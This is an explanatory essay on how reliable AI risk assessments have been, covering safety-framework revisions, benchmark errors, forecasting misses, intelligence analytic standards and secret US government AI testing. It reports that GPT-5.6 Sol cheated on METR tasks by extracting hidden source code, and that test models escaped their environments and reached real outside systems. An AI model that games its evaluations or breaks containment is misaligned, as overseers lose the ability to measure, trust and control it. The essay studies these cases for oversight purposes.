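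The three-day delay hardly matters, but the weak elicitation matters more, although Anthropic thought a large error was unlikely. The company responded by tracking such gaps and relaxing its rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It had reasons for both changes, since frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But because Anthropic had broken the rules before relaxing them, it should expect outsiders to ask whether it wanted better tests or easier compliance.

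Readers prompted another revision by pointing out an ambiguity in Anthropic's February 2026 policy. Its research threshold, two years of progress in one year, could mean doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or only doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily make the field advance twice as fast. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress.

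In July Anthropic revised the threshold again, so that a model crosses it only if progress as a whole accelerates. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but continues at the old rate with them. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what would have happened without it, yet the model remains below the threshold. Anthropic reasonably argues that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a sudden jump. But the threshold also determines when an outside review becomes compulsory, so changing the definition can affect who checks the company as well as what the company concludes.

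In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It had conceded in April that, on a very literal reading, many models already met the old wording. The new threshold is whether a model could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This seems closer to the actual danger, but Anthropic also removed the conflict between its policy and its verdict by changing the policy. Anthropic publishes a log of such changes, so outsiders can at least trace them.

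Its largest revision, also in February, changed the company's commitments. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful might set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, favoured honesty about constraints over commitments that a company would not keep, but expressed concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

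In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead address manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Because the framework no longer requires Capabilities Reports to cover persuasion, the lack of a warning about it in a report is not evidence of safety.

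### "Cannot rule out" and "as a precaution"

Developers often act as if a model might be dangerous without saying that it is. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the critical level of cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called this a preliminary assessment and had not classified the model as critical. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*.

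Developers have good reasons to use such language. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, so a model that fails a test may still have the capability. If an unnecessary safeguard does much less harm than a missed danger, a developer should act well before it is sure.

Saying only that a risk level cannot be ruled out can also postpone an inconvenient finding. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company said only that it could not rule out that Astra was critical, so it did not make the formal finding that would have required a halt. It tightened security and paused work on Astra that failed to meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that within days the company was also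 rewriting the framework. The public facts are consistent with either prompt action on incomplete evidence or a way around a rule that had become burdensome. OpenAI later placed Astra at the critical level.

Anthropic did almost the reverse with Opus 4.6. It stated that the model was below the threshold, then wrote much the same kind of report that a model above the threshold would have required. Outsiders can at least check that conclusion later.

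"Cannot rule out" is much harder to score. The phrase fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 60%, so the developer can't be shown wrong whether the model proves dangerous or harmless. Suppose a company uses the phrase for ten models, takes precautions with each, and two prove dangerous. Its forecasts would be well calibrated if it had privately given each model a 20% chance of being dangerous, but poor if it had given each 80%. Outsiders can't tell which from the phrase. Precautions also make the outcomes harder to judge, since a model that causes no harm behind strong safeguards may still have been dangerous without them. A developer could avoid much of this by publishing a rough probability and saying what later evidence would count against it.

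### How much independent oversight do developers promise?

Anthropic and OpenAI are more explicit than most developers about who decides. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored every company on each one. They supported each score with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

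Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest in governance, which includes oversight, at 20% versus 75%.

Independent checks were particularly rare. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

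These figures measure what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and that their scoring was subjective. One of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the framework from which they took their criteria, so another team might have weighted things differently. Anthropic's score predates its 2026 rewrite. Holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power may also be unfair, but this does not explain the governance gap, because other AI companies had already adopted the better practices.

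### Should developers assess themselves?

One argument for self-assessment is that developers have better access to their models. They can follow a model through training. They can also test a version that hardly ever refuses, which outsiders can do only with the developer's help. Another argument is that developers can act quickly. OpenAI restricted work on Astra based on preliminary results, whereas METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report took a month to appear. Much of the relevant expertise is also inside the companies. Anthropic writes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports, which is probably right, although Anthropic has an interest in saying so.

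One argument against self-assessment is that developers have a commercial interest in mild findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. They add that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on private information, and that readers of public material often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Longer reports only partly solve this. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

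The corrections partly support both sides. Anthropic found most of the documented errors itself, which suggests that its staff look for mistakes and have the access to find them. But outsiders know only about the errors it chose to disclose, and several times it responded to an error by loosening or rewording the rule. None of this shows bad faith, and some of the old rules were poor.

The case for self-assessment seems much stronger for measurement than for thresholds. Close access to a model helps a developer test it well, but gives the developer no special insight into how much risk the public should accept. A company that sets a threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it and can then reword the threshold has more discretion than its technical expertise justifies.

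## How accurate have AI assessments been so far?

Several of the best-known AI tests turned out to contain large errors, and forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Risk assessments are harder to judge because few events so far have shown whether they were right or wrong.

Most of the measurement errors described here are public because an organisation rechecked its own work, or a test it had recommended, and reported what it found. An organisation with many known errors may therefore just be more open than others.

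### Errors in measurement

METR's time horizon is one of the most quoted measures of AI progress. METR times or estimates how long each of about 230 tasks would take a skilled person, from one second to more than 20 hours. A model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

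METR (2026) explained in March that it had been fitting this curve wrongly. Its procedure penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had raised the estimates for strong models and tended to lower those for weak ones, so it had made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

This mistake was small compared with the remaining uncertainty, since a few tasks can evidently move the result by 40%. METR's corrected estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Using only the tasks METR keeps private would have lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the high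 scores may be genuine.

Doing better on short tasks can also lower a model's horizon. When METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

The human times are also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a set of noisy times, the longest are more likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of this figure.

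Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the horizons of recent models, but the results generally stayed within its published margins of error, which often span a factor of two in each direction. METR was fairly candid about this uncertainty, and the problem is partly that readers quote a single number. In January, one of the original work's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR (2026)). They may also overlook how much the horizon depends on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks about half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of little more than an hour.

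OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a more serious problem in June because it often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding these attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

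The right figure is not obvious, because a model that finds the hidden answer has shown real skill at breaking into things, though not the skill the task was supposed to measure. METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The judgment may well be correct, but METR's own test did little to support it.

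Some tests have faulty answers. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. After reviewing a random sample a second time, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In a later analysis, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. It concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve about 20% of the problems.

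Both error rates were much too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It had therefore found errors in 42% of the original 350.

The errors most weakened the conclusion about what models could not do. Epoch had in effect started with the 30% of problems that seemed out of reach and subtracted 10% for errors. Subtracting a third instead would have left nothing, if most of the faulty problems were among those that seemed out of reach. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's brief summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. If so, the old version understated what models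 could do but still compared them fairly well.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained that the benchmark had become contaminated, meaning that its problems could have appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

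OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this reversal. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were broken according to their labels. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The true share may be higher, because both reviews covered only flagged tasks and would have missed faults in the rest.

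These faults distort scores in both directions. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct programs, or instructions that left out something the tests required. Others had tests so lax that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have passed some broken tasks. Lax tests probably explain part of this, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

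OpenAI uses such results when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so these errors matter outside the research community. Anthropic admitted in November 2026 that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company also said results can change with details as minor as the order of the answer options.

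### Forecasts of AI progress

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over two years, task length would grow 8 times at the first rate and about 34 times at the second. A government preparing for an eightfold increase would have expected to have 24 months on the November estimate but only 14 on the February one.

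Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving models out one at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was good evidence that AISI had described the past correctly, but a check on past data can't show that a trend will continue.

AISI could not tell how far the new models had exceeded the trend, because its tests were too easy for them. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. They did this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps low to compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

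Forecasters who were not fitting curves have also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

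| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same general progress in AI lay behind all four of these results, so the forecasters' errors are better counted as one large mistake than as four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' probabilities about 1 in 500.

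Another panel underestimated existing AI capabilities. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median answer was after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that AI had already done it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies the model as OpenAI's o3.

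This mistake mattered because the experts' risk estimates depended on what AI could do. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, including this one. The experts didn't realise that models already had this ability, so by their own estimates they should have been more worried than they were.

Some forecasts did hold. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create danger by automating AI research or by letting models copy themselves outside human control. METR later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend, and again found the risk low. This is modest evidence, since METR was checking its own judgement over a fairly short period. METR's trend for software tasks has also been steadier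 than AISI's for cyber tasks. AISI calculated that the length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only slightly, to 4 months.

The 2022 forecasters were also right to expect that many unlikely disasters would not happen. They did not underestimate every technology, since they expected air-capture machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as the machines did. The group's median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. A forecaster probably needs a good reason to depart from the trend, although AISI's experience shows that the trend can be hard to identify.

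### Verdicts about danger

In 2025 OpenAI treated several new models as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It did so as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the models could give such help. A randomized trial from the same year is the best available check on such ratings.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions turned off. The other half had only the internet. Nobody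 taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. Participants with AI had trouble getting correct genetic sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

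The trial is too weak to show that the "High" ratings were false alarms, mainly because so few people in either group succeeded. Its 95% interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Some results also suggested that AI helped. Participants who used it were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

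Even a larger trial would not have tested exactly what the ratings covered. A safety rating has to allow for unusually capable or determined users, but most of the participants were undergraduates with four hours' training in using AI. They had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and OpenAI's ratings also covered later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, real attackers would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

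AISI, by contrast, found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The two findings could both be correct, because a person can write a sound plan and still lack the skill to carry it out. The danger then depends on which step stops most attackers, and neither study was designed to identify that step.

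A precautionary rating can be reasonable even if the model turns out to be safe. OpenAI gave no probability, so even a perfect trial could not show whether the company had been too cautious.

The clearest misjudgements of 2026 happened during testing, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and reached other organisations' real systems. The testers had assumed that the environment would contain the model, or that the model would keep to its assigned targets. This was an informal judgement that the setup was safe, and it was wrong. Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments, temporarily stopped many tests that involve internet access, and begun monitoring some of the others as they run.

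These incidents do not show how often containment fails, because the companies run many tests and outsiders mainly hear about the ones that go wrong. But they make METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol look less like an isolated problem, because in both cases the testers expected the model to attempt the task as set and it found another way.

### Do the errors lean one way?

| Case | What went wrong | Direction of the error |
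|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | A flaw in fitting the curve | Ability of recent models too high |
| FrontierMath | Errors in 42% of problems | Ability too low |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of tasks broken | Both directions |
| Cyber doubling time | New models exceeded both estimates | Progress too low |
| 2022 forecasts of AI results | Low probabilities for what happened | Progress too low |
| Forecasts of the virology test | Models had already passed | Ability too low |
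| Forecasts of the laboratory trial | 27% expected to succeed with AI, and 5% did | Practical help too high |
| Containment during tests | Models reached real systems | Danger too low |

Most of these errors were underestimates of AI's capabilities. The pattern is weaker than it seems, because the cases are not a random sample and several have a common cause. Progress sped up, so anyone who expected it to continue at its old pace would have guessed too low in all of those cases. If progress slowed, the same methods would start to produce forecasts that were too high.

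Scores are also likely to be too low regardless of the pace of AI progress. Incomplete elicitation understates a model's ability, and AISI's token limit for its cyber tasks does so by design. Researchers may also notice errors that lower scores sooner than errors that raise them. When a very strong model keeps failing a problem, someone is likely to check the answer key, but few people investigate a pass. Faults that inflate scores may therefore be more common than the record suggests.

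The laboratory trial is the most interesting exception. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists who predicted the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the central tasks, and Hong and colleagues report that the forecast for the group with AI was 27%. Both forecasts were too high, the second by a factor of about five.

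Part of this error had nothing to do with AI, because the forecasters thought laboratory work was easier for beginners than it is. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still within the trial's interval. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against their view of laboratory work than against their view of AI.

Still, experts seem to have underestimated how well models would do on a virology test and overestimated how much models would help a beginner in a laboratory. These errors can partly cancel out. An expert who wrongly thinks models will not pass the test until 2032, and also exaggerates what passing it would mean, could be roughly right about the danger today. Her estimate would become less accurate if she later corrected only one of the mistakes.

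Readers could reasonably assume that published forecasts of AI test scores are a little low, but they have much less reason to assume the same about forecasts of harm. There is also little evidence that forecasts of harm are too high, since it comes from one small trial of models from mid-2025.

### Why so few judgements can be scored

An assessment that a catastrophe is very unlikely is hard to test, because even a bad one will usually look correct. Suppose a developer thinks each of its models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a critic thinks the chance is 5%. The probability of seeing no catastrophe after 20 models is 82% if the developer is right and 36% if the critic is, so that outcome would favour the developer's estimate by only a little over 2 to 1. It would take about 73 harmless models in a row to favour it by 20 to 1, even if the models' risks were independent.

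Vague phrases such as "cannot rule out" also make assessments hard to score, but careful reasoning can too. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. METR is probably right on both points, but together they mean that neither more nor less misbehaviour would clearly prove it wrong. It considers the question impossible to settle with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

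Safeguards also hide how dangerous a model would have been without them. Hong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving participants models without the usual filters. But such trials are slow. The last session was in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

Scoring past judgements requires gathering them from system cards, risk reports and blog posts, then deciding what each one predicted. Much more information is available about public benchmarks than about developers' private tests, although, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out, much of the testing still happens inside the companies. METR and Epoch AI made scoring easier by publishing their corrections along with the size of the change.

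Confidentiality hides other judgements. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. Anyone scoring only published reports would not know whether a less favourable one had been withheld.

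Existing scoring schemes mostly rate developers or their models, not the accuracy of earlier assessments. SaferAI's researchers graded what developers promise in their safety frameworks. The security company Gray Swan has a new Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 indicators, including how often they cheat on tests. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. These figures could help someone check a developer's claims about a model.

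Scoring short-term forecasts would help with some of this, but probably not with the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the questions settled so far were as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as people who did badly. Someone's accuracy in predicting next year's test scores may therefore be a poor guide to whether to trust their estimate of the long-term danger. The tournament's next group of questions will have answers in 2030.

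## How do classified assessments differ from public ones, and are they more accurate?

A classified assessment can use secret sources and describe dangerous details, but few people can check it. American intelligence agencies partly make up for this with a slow drafting process and written rules about evidence and uncertainty. The US government's secret AI testing follows a separate framework, which the White House has refused to publish. Researchers who scored secret forecasts about world affairs found them fairly accurate, but there is little evidence that secret information was the reason.

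### How intelligence agencies write an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a joint written judgement by the American intelligence agencies, and it is usually classified. According to the public version of the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, senior officials, military leaders or leaders of Congress usually request an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, which manages the process, can also start one.

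The council's specialist on the subject writes terms of reference, which set out the main questions, who will draft the text and when it is due. The agencies comment on these terms, and then one or more analysts write a draft. The council critiques the draft before sending it to the agencies.

Representatives of the agencies go through the draft estimate line by line and decide how much confidence to place in each main judgement. They also discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the intelligence. An agency that still disagrees can have its dissent recorded in the estimate. The heads of the agencies then review the draft under the director of national intelligence, and the approved version goes to the president and other senior officials. The process normally takes at least several months.

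AI developers could learn from two parts of this procedure. Critics can object to the question before anyone knows the answer, which makes it harder to choose a question that will produce a comfortable result. Readers also learn who disagreed. At Anthropic, internal objections to a risk report reach the chief executive and the board, but the company does not have to publish them.

The procedure also has weaknesses. Agencies that negotiate every line may settle on wording vague enough for all to accept. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if they all relied on the same source. Several months is too long for many AI questions, since a finding such as AISI's on the Cooling Tower range can go out of date within weeks.

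### Directive 203 and system cards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their reasoning in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive covers their analysis in general, including National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). It requires analysis to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available information, and it adds nine narrower rules.

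Under these rules, analysts must describe how good their sources are, including how old the information is and whether someone might be deceiving them. They must separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and explain what would change if an important assumption proved wrong. They must also consider plausible alternative explanations, say whether a major judgement differs from earlier analysis, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

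When analysts state how likely something is, they must use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive treats confidence separately from probability. An analyst may think an event is likely but have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is thin. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

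System cards have no comparable rules. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. But developers can still describe the risk in their own words. Under Directive 203, Anthropic would have had to replace "very low but not negligible" with one of the seven terms, and OpenAI would have had to say more than "cannot rule out".

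The scale would still work badly for catastrophes, because it has no term for probabilities below 1%. If a developer put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and a critic put it at 4%, the developer would have no term to use, and the critic would have to write "almost no chance" even though her estimate is forty times higher. Assessors of rare disasters would do better to give a number.

A good system card can describe the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing allowed, so that someone with access to the model can repeat the test. This is an advantage over intelligence reports that rely on human sources, because an analyst can describe a source's reliability, but nobody can repeat what the source saw or heard.

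An analyst can follow the directive and still be wrong. Each agency has to evaluate its products against the standards, and ODNI runs its own reviews and prepares the findings for Congress. But van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, questioned whether the scale used for these ratings is reliable or valid. Raters can see whether an analyst discussed alternatives, but they usually have to wait for events to know whether the analyst was right.

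Congress may soon turn the standards into law. Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) repeats most of the directive. It would also require nearly every product that draws on several kinds of intelligence to include a section explaining its sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, and how its judgements have changed. Texts under 300 words and items for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt. Agencies would have to measure how well they follow the standards and use the results to inform Congress.

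A later director could not then simply abandon the standards. But the bill takes its probability terms from Directive 203 instead of listing them, so the executive branch might still be able to change those terms.

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) announced in May that it had passed the bill 14 to 3, and issued its formal report in August. The House intelligence committee has approved its own version (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*). The previous year's act became law as part of the annual defence bill (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*). If Congress takes the same route again, section 603 will have to wait for a defence bill whose future was still uncertain in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

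Even if section 603 passes, it may not apply to the government's new AI tests. It covers intelligence products that combine several kinds of sources, and a benchmark score from the National Security Agency (NSA) is probably not such a product.

### What outsiders could check before 2026

One example of a public government assessment is CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

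Outsiders could check much of this. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a researcher with enough computing power could run them on the public benchmarks. Readers could also see which models CAISI chose and judge whether GPT-5-mini was a fair choice for the cost comparison. But some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders could not repeat those tests exactly.

Some of the dispute was about what the results meant. Eric Hartford, a developer of open AI models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had presented weak safety training as a security threat and had found no hidden backdoor. His objection could be right even if every score was correct. A model that obeys malicious requests is easier to misuse, but that is not evidence that its maker planned to harm users.

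CAISI also had a conflict of interest in judging a Chinese company, because the Commerce Department had told it to defend American technology against foreign regulation. Publication did not remove this conflict, but it let readers look at the results and discount the conclusions.

### How American testing became secret

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold.

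Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and they can choose those partners together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, point out that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

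Under the order, officials are to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they do not have to tell Congress or the public anything. The order does not mention CAISI, although officials must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of the agency that houses it. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, the order creates no equivalent test for biological weapons or for models that escape human control.

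By the following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times that relies on unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

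The halt may have been temporary at first, but more secrecy followed. The departments finished the framework by the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would show it only to participating companies, so other developers would not know the rules. It was unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners.

No one has to publish the results either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to say whether a model was reviewed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but the public doesn't know what the review found.

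On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to obtain the framework and related records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's view that the executive branch is choosing, without any legal authority, which products companies can release. This goes further than the text of the order, which lets developers decline to take part. But officials could still put considerable informal pressure on a company, and outsiders cannot judge how voluntary the framework is without reading it.

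A White House spokesperson defended the secrecy partly by saying that officials need not share information with everyone merely because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

In September, Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request to four groups of documents. But on 30 October, the government refused to release any of them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

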